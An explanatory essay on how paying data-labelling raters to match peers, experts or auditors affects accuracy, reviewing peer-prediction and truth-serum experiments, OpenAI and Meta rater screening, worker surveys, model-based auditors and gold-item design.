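How far an auditor's mistake spreads depends on how people respond to being paid to match someone. Researchers have paid people for matching a majority, a single stranger, a hiring expert and a team of skilled forecasters. In several of these experiments the pay made people more accurate. But in a game where a false answer could earn more than a true one, many people learnt to give the false answer.

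### Penalties for disagreeing with the majority

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. They asked people online to classify a website's content and scored the answers to five questions, and 2,055 people completed the study. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. People who faced a penalty for disagreeing with the majority averaged 2.54, and people who read a description of a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum averaged 2.55. Pay for accuracy had no significant effect.

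The two successful schemes raised the share of correct answers from about 42% to 51%. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) summarise Shaw and colleagues' explanation that raters work more objectively when they think about how others would answer. A rater's first impression of a website may be hasty or eccentric, and wondering what someone else would say could prompt a second look. This would also explain why paying for accuracy, which doesn't prompt raters to think about others, did so little.

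But the experiment recorded only people's answers, not what they were thinking, and the two schemes differed from the control in other ways. A penalty may make people careful because they dislike losing money. The truth serum description told people that honesty would earn them the most, which could itself have affected their answers. Comparing so many schemes also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, with only about 140 people per scheme on average. And even if the explanation is right, thinking about other people's answers helps only when those people are mostly right.

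Buyers who use gold items are roughly paying for accuracy. Paying for accuracy failed here, so a bonus for correct answers won't necessarily improve the labels.

### The truth serum as a promise

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The score rewards accurate predictions and answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted.

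The scheme relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who finds a joke offensive might expect 40% of people to agree, but expect people who aren't offended to predict a lower figure. The offended person therefore expects more people to answer "offensive" than the group predicts, and expects to score well by giving that answer.

Few people in the experiments have had the chance to reason this way. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) points out that researchers usually tell participants that truthful answers will earn the most, without explaining how the scoring works. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work just as well if nobody calculated a score. The promise may even be false, since truthful answers earn the most only if the other participants are truthful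 too.

The promise of truth serum scoring can reduce false claims. Lehmann describes experiments in which Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. People claimed to know more of the invented names when they earned a small payment for each name they said they recognised, but the truth serum wording removed almost all of that increase. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the promise and only showed people their scores as they went along. Those participants also claimed fewer invented names as the survey progressed, which is better evidence for the scoring itself, though there were only 27 of them.

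A later study, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022), found no clear effect. It repeated a 2021 study by Schoenegger in which the truth serum had changed the pattern of answers to four of seven opinion questions, but this time reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The 706 participants, all from the UK, said how far they agreed with statements on subjects such as torture and free will. Those in the truth serum group read that an algorithm from MIT would score their truthfulness and that the top third would earn an extra £1.

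Their answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions. One difference came close to significance, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scheme had no effect, and the threshold was below the usual 0.05 because there were seven tests. The average effect was smaller than in the original study, 0.087 compared with 0.117 on a scale where 0 means identical patterns of answers. Schoenegger and Verheyen had designed the study to detect effects of about 0.1, so they don't rule out a smaller one.

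These results are compatible with Weaver and Prelec's. Nobody had a financial reason to misstate an opinion about torture, so a promise to reward honesty had little dishonesty to correct. Weaver and Prelec, by contrast, had paid people to exaggerate. Raters scored on agreement are more like the people Weaver and Prelec paid. But opinion questions have no correct answers, so the failed replication can't show whether the wording makes raters more accurate.

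### Matching one stranger

Peer-agreement pay is much easier to explain to raters than the truth serum. Huang and Fu (2013) asked people to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid them a bonus if their count matched another randomly chosen rater's. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) report in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* that this bonus raised accuracy more than checking people against gold items did.

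This result is surprising because a gold item for this task can contain the right count, while another rater's count may be wrong. The advantage of matching peers therefore can't come from their answers being a better reference. Perhaps people take more care when another person is involved, as Shaw and colleagues would predict.

The task also suits peer-agreement pay unusually well. Faltings and colleagues note that the possible answers in this experiment and in Shaw's were about equally likely, so no answer was a safe guess. Two strangers who want to match on the number of nouns have little choice but to count them. But when nearly all the posts being judged are harmless, raters can match most of the time by answering "harmless" without reading.

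### A false hint about a photograph

Faltings and colleagues tested what happens when raters share a guess by suggesting one to some of them. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The right number was 34. Some people first read that images like this one contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and others got no hint.

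The researchers combined these hints with five kinds of pay. One group got a flat five cents. The others got one cent plus a possible bonus, which the researchers set so that they expected total pay to be about the same:

- Some could earn four cents for a "reasonable count", with no explanation of what counted as reasonable.
- With peer-agreement pay, the four cents depended on coming within one of another person's count.
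- A scheme called the *peer truth serum* also required a match, but paid one cent if the matching answer was close to the stated average and six cents if it was anything else.
- The last group read the same Bayesian truth serum text that Shaw and colleagues had used.

The table gives the mean error, which is the distance between a group's average count and 34.

| Pay | No hint | False hint (60) | True hint (34) |
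|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Peer-agreement pay | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum text | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Without a bonus, the false hint increased the error from 1.07 to 5.63 (p = 0.027). Raters shared this bias, so hiring more of them would not have removed it. Peer-agreement pay appeared to reduce the error to 3.34, but chance could easily explain that improvement (p = 0.13). The peer truth serum reduced the error to 0.80, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The evidence that the serum did better than peer-agreement pay is weaker (p = 0.06).

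Error was largest among people shown the Bayesian truth serum text, both with the false hint and with no hint, although the text had helped in Shaw's experiment. It also confused people. Of those who saw it, 28.5% found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other kinds of pay.

### Why the peer truth serum rewards surprising matches

The rule behind the one-cent and six-cent bonuses is a simple formula. Let *R*(*x*) be the share of raters whom the buyer expects to give answer *x* before anyone looks at the item, and let *c* be a constant. A rater who reports *x* earns

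*c* / *R*(*x*) if another rater also reports *x*, and nothing otherwise.

A match therefore pays more the rarer the answer is. Suppose that raters call 10% of posts hateful, and that one rater judges a post hateful and thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater will agree. With a fixed four-cent bonus for matching, "hateful" earns 1.6 cents on average and "harmless" earns 2.4 cents, so the rater earns more by lying. Under the serum with *c* at one cent, the honest answer pays more, because "hateful" earns an average of 0.4/0.1, or 4 cents, and "harmless" earns 0.6/0.9, or about 0.7 cents.

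Under the serum, a rarer answer doesn't always pay more. A rater who judges a post harmless might think there is only a 7% chance that another rater will call it hateful. For this rater, "hateful" is worth 0.7 cents and "harmless" slightly more than one cent, so honesty again pays best.

Each scheme rewards honesty only if raters hold certain beliefs. Under peer-agreement pay, each rater must believe that their own answer is the one another rater is most likely to give. The condition for the serum is weaker: reaching an answer must raise the rater's estimate of its popularity by a larger factor than it raises the estimate for any other answer. In the example, judging the post hateful raised the expected share of "hateful" answers from 10% to 40%, a factor of four, while the share for "harmless" fell. Both conditions also assume that the other raters are honest. Faltings and colleagues point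 out that the serum has another equilibrium in which everyone reports the rarest answer.

### How much the photograph shows

The experiment used one photograph, and its measure of error can hide individual mistakes, since answers of 24 and 44 average to the correct 34. Many people probably did count, because the answers under the serum peaked clearly at the true number. But the instructions may have helped, since an offer of six times as much for an answer away from the average suggests that the average may be wrong.

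The groups also worked at different times, so the people in them may have differed. Faltings and colleagues ran an extra group for a flat one cent with no bonus, to check whether the higher guaranteed pay had attracted different people. This group's error with the false hint was 2.84, which is half the error of the people who got five cents and smaller than the 3.34 under peer-agreement pay. Peer-agreement pay was therefore no improvement over a flat one cent, though the serum's error of 0.80 was still lower.

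Of these schemes, the bonus for a "reasonable" count is the closest to an unseen auditor, because somebody would judge the answer and the rater didn't know how. The bonus didn't improve accuracy. With the false hint, the error was slightly larger with the bonus than without it, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.38).

When raters were offered a bonus and given the true hint, their error was 9.10, significantly worse than the 2.94 without a bonus (p = 0.011). If they had taken "reasonable" to mean "near the stated average", the hint should have helped them. The result is therefore better evidence that a vague standard harms accuracy than that raters copy whatever they think the judge expects. An actual auditor would also give feedback, from which raters could learn what "reasonable" meant.

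### Learning the bias from other answers

Setting the serum's payments requires knowing *R*, the answers that raters would give without looking. Faltings and colleagues knew the bias because they had planted it. A buyer who already knew that raters leaned towards a particular wrong answer could warn them instead.

Radanovic and colleagues remove this requirement by calculating *R* from the answers to all the tasks in a batch. A match on answer *x* earns α × (1/*R*(*x*) − 1), where α sets the size of the payments, and a mismatch costs α. Someone who picks *x* without reading the item matches with probability *R*(*x*), so the expected gain is

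*R*(*x*) × α × (1/*R*(*x*) − 1) − (1 − *R*(*x*)) × α = 0

Guessing earns nothing on average, whichever answer the rater picks. If all raters always give the same answer, *R* for that answer is 1 and they also earn nothing.

They tested the scheme on students in an artificial intelligence course who marked one another's quizzes for bonus points. The students had the correct solutions in front of them. On the first two quizzes, how the points were awarded made no significant difference. For the third quiz, each student marked ten partial solutions instead of four, and the marks disagreed with the teaching assistants' as follows.

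| How students earned bonus points | Students | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of points | 14 | 11.98% |
| Agreement with another student | 16 | 10.48% |
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |

The serum did significantly better than simple agreement (p = 0.026) and barely significantly better than fixed points (p = 0.0497). Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons, and the other two quizzes had shown no such difference. Simple agreement did not do significantly better than fixed points. The teaching assistants also decided what counted as an error, but they had a written solution to follow, so they had less room for personal habits than an auditor of hate speech has.

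Even if the serum works as intended, it would not stop an auditor's mistake from spreading. It corrects a lean towards one answer across all items, whereas a mistaken rule applies to one kind of item. The serum also pays extra when raters match on an uncommon label, even if they match because they share a mistake. In the earlier example, 80% of raters had learnt to label every post that quotes a slur as hateful, and about 82% of the labels on such posts were "hateful". If raters use that label for 10% of all posts and *c* is one cent, a rater who knows that a slur-quoting post is harmless expects 8.2 cents for calling it hateful and 0.2 cents for calling it harmless.

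### Matching a hiring expert

The experiment closest to an ordinary audit is by Harris (2011), in *You're Hired! An Examination of Crowdsourcing Incentive Models in Human Resource Tasks*. A recruiter with 14 years of experience rated 48 real résumés, 16 for each of three management jobs. Harris then asked online raters to do the same, at six cents a résumé. Some raters could earn a bonus for each rating that matched the recruiter's, some faced a cut in pay for each mismatch, and some had both. (Harris never actually carried out the cuts.)

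In one version of the task, raters only had to mark each résumé as relevant or not. The recruiter considered 17 of the 48 relevant.

| Pay | Share of the recruiter's picks that raters found | Share of raters' picks that the recruiter shared |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 33% | 47% |
| Bonus for matching | 67% | 82% |
| Penalty for not matching | 54% | 68% |
| Both | 78% | 82% |

These are large differences. About 35% of randomly chosen picks would have matched the recruiter's, so the raters on flat pay did little better than chance. When Harris used a five-point scale instead, all three kinds of incentive again produced more agreement than flat pay.

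However, Harris used the same recruiter's ratings to award the bonus and to measure accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that people paid to match a recruiter do so more often. If the recruiter had undervalued candidates with career gaps, raters who guessed this would have counted as more accurate. Independent ratings from a second recruiter would have helped to show whether raters were judging candidates better or just getting better at guessing the first recruiter's answers.

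Raters with incentives spent more time on each résumé, which suggests they read more carefully and is some evidence of better judgement. But the incentives also changed how raters used the five-point scale. Those who could earn a bonus gave higher ratings overall, as the recruiter had done, while those who faced a penalty stayed closer to the middle, which Harris interprets as caution. The bonuses came only after the task, so raters could not use them to learn the recruiter's habits during it, as they could with an auditor who corrects them every week.

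### Matching skilled forecasters

Karger and colleagues (2021) avoided the circularity by checking people's answers against real events. According to Lehmann, they gave 1,284 people ten forecasting questions and randomly assigned them to three kinds of pay. One group got a flat fee, another was paid according to how close its forecasts came to what happened, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

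The people who tried to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate about the events themselves than those on flat pay. They were slightly less accurate than people paid for being right, but the difference was not significant. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

This is the strongest experimental support for audits. Participants had good reason to think the superforecasters would be close to the truth, and they had no list of the superforecasters' habits to study, so the best way to predict them was to research the question. Lehmann cautions that an expert with private knowledge may leave it out because the reference group is unlikely to share it. This reservation also applies to auditors.

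Experiments from 2025 also find that people make an effort to match a good reference. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. Compared with flat pay, this improved accuracy about as much as scoring against the actual outcomes did.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) measured effort directly. Their participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could guess at once or do an extra, unpaid task to see a marble drawn from the true box. One group got a flat fee, one bet on the right answer, and one made "peer bets", whose value depended on what other participants chose. The group betting on the right answer did the most extra tasks, followed by the peer bettors and then the flat-fee group. People who did more of these tasks also guessed more accurately.

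Unlike most tests of truth serums, this one explained the payments in full and never told participants that honesty was best, so it tested the scheme itself. But nobody had taught participants a habit that the other bettors shared, so only the box gave them a reason to prefer one answer. Lehmann mentions a separate 2025 experiment in which a very similar betting scheme did not make reports more truthful, and judges the evidence on all such schemes "limited and generally weak".

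### When a false report pays more

In the experiments on forecasts and marbles, people who wanted to match had good reason to look for the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested what people do when a false report can pay better. They told players a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. A house gives out M&M's and gummy bears, and is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. Each child secretly gets one sweet from the same house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child based on that child's report and the others' reports.

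In the first version, three players faced these payments, with each player's report compared to that of one other player chosen at random.

| | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You report M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You report gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

These payments come from peer prediction and reward honesty if everyone else is honest. A player who gets M&M's can infer that the house is probably type B and that another player has about a 59% chance of having M&M's too. The player can then expect about $0.92 for telling the truth and about $0.67 for lying. But if all the players say "M&M's" whatever they receive, each gets $1.50 every round, compared with an average of $0.91 when everyone is honest.

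Each group played 20 rounds. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they could see a summary of earlier reports. The share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while about 5% of games ended with everyone telling the truth. When the researchers made the two false agreements equally profitable, players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet.

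The researchers then tried payments that removed these agreements or made them unprofitable. Players mostly stopped coordinating on them but didn't become honest, and the players didn't settle on the truth in any of these games. When players got a flat 90 cents a round instead, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

This result favors flat pay, but the game made honesty unusually easy. Players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. A rater has to read the item first, and flat pay gives no reason to do so. The flat-pay players also played alone and saw no one else's reports. The instructions stressed that any claim was acceptable, which probably lowered *h*, the personal cost of misreporting. Raters who have agreed to follow guidelines may be more reluctant to misreport.

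Faltings and colleagues object that a repeated game like this is far from normal online work, where raters seldom meet the same people again. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) says that experimental results conflict on whether false agreements are a problem in practice, but that there is compelling evidence that they matter.

The objection is weaker for audits, because a rater may never deal with the same peer twice but can get corrections from the same auditor for months, and has to learn only that auditor's habits. The players in *Trick or Treat* had to find a false answer that two or three strangers would also choose, and they couldn't discuss it. Nearly half the groups in the first version did this within 20 rounds.

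### A test with a mistaken auditor

None of these experiments gave raters an auditor whom the researchers knew to be wrong. Harris treated the recruiter as correct, and Karger and colleagues chose forecasters for their accuracy. Faltings and colleagues planted a false number, but the raters' bonuses depended on other raters or on an undefined idea of what was reasonable. In the Halloween game, false reports earned more, but the players didn't have to judge anything and nobody corrected them.

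Together, these experiments suggest that copying is likely, because people will misreport something they know if it pays, and they work hard to predict a reference they can't see. But the experiments don't show how many raters would abandon their own judgement to follow a mistaken auditor.

A direct test would use items with answers that anyone can verify and an auditor who follows a wrong rule on one kind of item. All the raters would get the same corrections, but only half would have pay that depended on matching the auditor. If more of the paid group followed the rule on items the auditor never saw, the difference would come from the incentive, since both groups had the same chance to learn the rule. The researchers could then pay everyone a flat fee to give their own opinion of new items, with no further audits. Raters who believed the rule would still apply it, while those who had only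 been predicting the auditor would go back to their own answers.

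## What companies and raters report about being scored by auditors

Without an experiment that uses a mistaken auditor, the best evidence comes from the companies that buy labels and the raters who produce them. Two research papers describe how OpenAI and Meta tested raters for agreement with the companies' own staff. Evidence on more recent practice comes from leaked instructions, a union survey and press interviews. These sources show how much a rater can lose by disagreeing with an auditor, but they seldom record a rater believing one answer and submitting another.

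### How OpenAI and Meta chose their raters

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI hired raters through Scale AI, a data company, to compare texts written by a language model. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They reported that many pairs of texts were too similar for either to be clearly better. People often disagreed about these pairs, which made it hard for Scale to control quality. The researchers also warned against letting the same raters judge the finished model, because a high rating would show that the model had learnt to please those raters, but not that the raters had looked for the right things.

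For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how it chose them. Candidates flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic or political passages, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. OpenAI's researchers labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers marked these responses out of seven. Candidates were also asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers treated the cutoffs as flexible and made the final choice subjectively.

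*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta gave prospective raters for the language model of the same name, which it released that year. The first test covered grammar, reading and writing style. The second and third compared candidates' answers with Meta's, and the fourth asked candidates to write responses to at least six prompts.

| Test | Reference answer | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
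| OpenAI: flag sensitive text | Researchers' own labels | About 75% |
| OpenAI: rank responses | Researchers' own rankings | About 75% |
| Meta: judge sensitive topics and rank answers | Meta's criteria | 80% |
| Meta: grade and rank answers | Preferences of team members | 27 of 31 questions, or 87% |

These cutoffs are high for questions on which experts disagree. In earlier work on summaries, two researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If that held for OpenAI's ranking test, a researcher graded against a colleague's answers would score just under 75% on average. But the score depends heavily on whose answers are used for grading. If every comparison is equally contentious, researchers who agree with one another 73% of the time each give the majority answer about 84% of the time, so the same researcher would score about 84% when graded against the team's majority answers.

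On Meta's 31 questions, a candidate who shares the team's view 84% of the time would average 26 matches, one short of passing, and have about a 43% chance of passing. A candidate who raised that rate to 90% by guessing what the team liked would have about an 81% chance. *Llama 2* describes the test as a measure of agreement with Meta's "quality assessment criteria", but the people who passed were those who "agreed with our preferences". The difference matters because a company can write down its criteria and teach them, while raters have to guess its preferences.

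*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related practice in which researchers select raters who perform well, for instance by agreeing often, as "super raters".

OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, against 77.3% for a second group hired from the same vendors without testing. The company hired the second group to see whether its models also pleased people who had not produced the training data. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had also chosen the first group for their writing and for the range of topics they felt able to judge. It does suggest that a single entry test doesn't make raters uniform, though a running score with weekly corrections could have a stronger effect.

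Meta kept checking its raters' work after hiring them. Content managers approved a piece of writing only if it followed the prompt, fitted the conversation, contained no language errors and avoided several kinds of harmful content. They corrected small faults themselves and rejected anything worse, with written advice on improving it. Most of these are rules a rater can look up, so matching the content managers mostly meant doing the job well. *Llama 2* doesn't say whether rejections counted against the rater.

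OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and rewrote confusing instructions. Its instructions told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Because the instructions stated this change, raters didn't have to work out the new standard from a falling score. In an anonymous survey, OpenAI's raters mostly said they enjoyed the work and appreciated how the researchers communicated with them. However, only 19 people replied, and OpenAI had chosen its raters partly for agreeing with it.

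### Auditors who may not give reasons

Leaked instructions show a less open arrangement at OpenAI in 2026. Cox interviewed three people working on various OpenAI projects and obtained the instructions, which are for contractors who audit other contractors' work. Part of these auditors' job is to catch raters who use AI. The auditors may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. They also may not use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the instructions. They look for signs such as repetitive words, frequent dashes and suspiciously quick work.

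The document also instructs them, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," because raters who know the signs can hide them. This is sensible, since every correction shows raters a little more of how the auditor thinks. But a rater who is wrongly suspected can't rebut the charge without knowing the reasons for it.

Such mistakes could be common even with fairly good auditors. Suppose 10% of raters use AI, and auditors catch 80% of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the others. Among 1,000 raters, the auditors would suspect 80 who had used AI and 45 who had not, so more than a third of the suspects would be innocent. These numbers are invented, and Cox's sources didn't give real ones. Two of the sources said people had lost their jobs for using AI. A contractor showed Cox an apparent termination letter that mentioned problems with "authenticity", and admitted having used AI.

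One contractor says people in Slack work channels often post an example and ask whether it is AI, and the answer is usually yes. Most of the examples may really be machine-written, or people in the channels may have become quick to suspect AI. Either way, an honest rater who reads these discussions learns what looks suspicious and has a reason to avoid dashes and slow down, even if the work gets no better.

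Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. 凤凰网's 2026 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows another Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She and several hundred others wrote questions for a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results further.

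Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose AI she was training or what the project was for. A rater who doesn't know the purpose of a label can't ask which answer would serve it. She has to learn what the client wants from the instructions and the reviewers, which makes it harder to recognise when a reviewer is mistaken.

The lists Katya wrote could make auditing fairer, because an auditor with such a list can point to the item that an answer fails. AI companies pay for the lists because no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. But somebody has to judge whether the lists are right, and Katya's went to reviewers. Her account is one person's experience of a project that stopped two days after she joined, and it doesn't include how the reviewers scored her or whether she ever changed an answer to suit them.

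### What a mismatch can cost

Raters' willingness to contradict an auditor depends partly on what losing the job would mean for them. The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, announced in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week. A quarter of the 160 respondents relied on public assistance.

For a rater on this pay who expects to need four weeks to find similar work, losing the job would cost $1,740. Suppose this rater is one mismatch away from losing it, the auditor checks one item in twenty, and the expected answer is ten percentage points more likely to match than the honest one. Giving the expected answer is then worth $8.70 on that item, more than half an hour's pay. With the $20 penalty used earlier, a similar choice was worth 15 cents. Most raters are not this close to the cutoff on most days.

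Many respondents also lacked the training or time to be sure of their answers. 87% reported being regularly assigned tasks without adequate training. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The report lists "unclear evaluation metrics" as one of the ways workers lack control. A rater who has little training and little time, and doesn't know how the score works, has fewer grounds to dispute an auditor's correction. However, a union that campaigns for these workers ran the survey, and 160 people can't represent every rater in the United States.

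Disputes at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor that supplies raters to Google, suggest that complaining may be risky for raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) cites a WIRED report that more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. Employees allege that GlobalLogic suppressed discussion of pay, banned internal social channels and fired organisers, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Two raters complained to the US National Labor Relations Board.

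These are allegations about pay and organising rather than about disputed labels. But a ban on social channels would also affect scoring, because raters who can't talk to one another have trouble discovering that two auditors correct the same answer in opposite directions. Such a contradiction would be the best evidence that the raters aren't at fault.

Some of the people affected were specialists. In 2023, Google's project began recruiting its own "super raters": writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees in specific fields. They got the title for their expertise, not for agreeing with researchers. If an auditor without that expertise checks their work, a mismatch is more likely to be the auditor's mistake than it would be with ordinary raters. Counting every mismatch as the rater's error therefore wastes the expertise the buyer paid for.

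The pressure also varies from person to person. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), better-paid AI trainers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time employees with a side job. A salaried employee can more easily risk losing the side job over a disputed label than someone who has just been laid off. If both disagree with the auditor, the dataset is more likely to record the employee's view.

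### Changing an answer to match

The most direct reports of raters deferring to requesters come from a review by Munir and colleagues, who cite three studies for their claim that raters guess what the requester wants. They also report that raters often say buyers disapprove of subjective answers, because departing from the instructions can lead to unpaid work and platform-wide penalties. Some women put up with harassment because being seen as a troublemaker brings lower ratings and lost work, and people who won't report harassment for that reason seem unlikely to contest a label.

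The review can show that such complaints recur, but not how many labels raters changed. It also doesn't always separate the effect of pay from other causes. Munir and colleagues cite research by Wallace and colleagues in which one group was 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised data. In one passage, the review describes the group as volunteers and attributes their accuracy to motivation. In another, it attributes their accuracy to direct experience of the subject, in which case the result would not be evidence about incentives.

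Survey researchers have studied similar behaviour. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, compare raters to survey respondents, some of whom deliberately give wrong answers to later questions to reduce the burden of the survey. Respondents may start to say "no" once they notice that every "yes" brings more questions. Similarly, a rater who notices that every disagreement leads to an exchange with the auditor can save time by agreeing. On Appen, for example, acknowledging an auditor's feedback is quicker than disputing it.

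Eckman and colleagues also compare raters to survey interviewers, each of whom pushes answers slightly in one direction. These effects cancel out across many interviewers but can bias the results when there are only a few, so good surveys use many and let none dominate. The comparison fits auditors even better. They check only a sample, so a few can cover a large team, and each auditor's habits reach every rater they correct.

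Raters who disagree can also discuss an item until they reach a consensus. Munir and colleagues find that structured discussion can improve accuracy, because people explain their reasons and bring up context that a label leaves out. In conflict zones, where disagreement over hate speech can reach 71%, they think only discussion among local experts can resolve it.

Those benefits depend on people being free to stay unconvinced. A rater near the cutoff who meets the auditor has a reason to concede even if the auditor's argument is weak. In the data, conceding looks the same as being persuaded, because either way both people give the same label. A buyer who counts that as two independent opinions will overestimate how certain the label is. Keeping the answers from before the meeting would at least preserve a record of their disagreement.

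### When the auditor is an AI model

Raters need time to learn a human auditor's habits, but if the auditor is a language model, they may be able to ask it for the answer.

Munir and colleagues warn that language models used as auditors, as in *Auto-Features*, tend to favour managers and decision-makers over the people their decisions harm. The models follow formal policy closely but underestimate coded insults to disabled people that members of the community recognise. A rater who correctly flagged such an insult would lose points.

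*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared toxicity labels from Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with existing labels from people on 1,251,487 news site comments. Haiku flagged 65.1% of the comments that people had considered toxic and 18.8% of those they had not. Kappa was 0.25, well short of close agreement. These figures imply that people considered about 7.6% of the comments toxic. The study wasn't about auditing raters, but its results can be used to calculate what would happen if a buyer scored raters against Haiku.

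| What the rater does | Agreement with Haiku | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the human label | 80% | 100% |
| Calls every comment harmless without reading | 78% | 92% |
| Copies Haiku | 100% | 80% |

A rater who reproduced the human labels perfectly would barely outscore one who never read a comment. Both would fall far below a typical cutoff, and only a rater who copied Haiku would pass. Part of the gap exists because Haiku flagged 22.3% of the comments, about three times as many as people did, so a buyer could narrow it by making the model flag fewer. The human labels can be disputed too, but even if they are wrong, the table applies to any buyer who wants people's judgement and scores it against a model that differs this much from them.

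Copying would be harder for a rater who didn't know which model the buyer uses or how the buyer words the request. Munir and colleagues note that small changes in wording can change a model's decisions about what to remove. But a rater with a similar chatbot could still make a good guess, without the months of feedback needed to predict a human auditor.

Bans on AI use matter to the scoring as well as to the data. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid contractors from using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI's ban on auditors using AI is just as important. If a rater and an auditor secretly asked the same chatbot, they would agree nearly every time, and the buyer would take their agreement as a sign of careful work even though neither had read the item.

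Raters can also copy a model without meaning to. Many now check labels suggested by a model, which is faster than writing their own. Eckman and colleagues explain that people may trust the suggestions too much and leave errors in place. Survey respondents similarly tend to report that their previous answer still applies when an interviewer reminds them of it. Possible causes include incentives, belief in authority and mental shortcuts, but Eckman and colleagues say researchers still need to test which of these matter in labelling. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the suggestion until the rater has answered would stop it from influencing an honest rater, but a rater whose pay depends on matching the model would still try to predict it.

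A single model can also audit every rater on a project, so they can all learn the same mistake from it, with no second auditor to contradict it. But a buyer can test a model far more thoroughly than a person, for example by having it relabel 1.25 million comments before it scores its first rater, which few human auditors could do.

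## Ways to score raters that reward less guessing

Raters have a reason to guess the expected answer whether the auditor is a person or a model. To weaken that reason, a buyer has to change what raters are scored on. A rater who only predicts the auditor's answers would still pass under most of the alternatives, but some are useful anyway because honest raters score just as well as those who guess.

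### Gold items that nobody disputes

The simplest change is to use only gold items with undisputed answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues give a procedure for finding them among comparisons of chatbot responses. A reward model estimates the probability *p* that people would prefer the first response, and software then calculates

certainty = 2 × |*p* − ½|

This is 0 when the model predicts an even split and 1 when it predicts that everyone will agree. The software keeps the items with the most certain predictions, from a few tens to about a hundred, and experts can then remove any unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the items in the most certain tenth.

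They tested such items on 90 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses to nine prompts, two of which were gold items. For half the people, the gold items looked like all the others. The other half saw the same two items with an added instruction to pick a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold items right.

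| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven items: people who passed | People who missed a gold item |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told people which response to pick | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated the two kinds of people by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7. With only 45 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. One instructed item told people to pick a response full of advice on hurting an ex, although the task was to choose the safer response. Someone who compared the responses carefully but overlooked the added sentence would have failed it.

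The other seven items also had clear answers, because the researchers kept only those on which a reward model strongly favoured the recorded choice. The experiment therefore tested whether gold items show how carefully raters judge easy items, and it provides little evidence about hard ones.

Gold items that raters can easily recognise are a poor measure of the rest of their work, but buyers still use them. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge long videos, used trivial checks for 10% of its items and discarded every rating from anyone who failed one.

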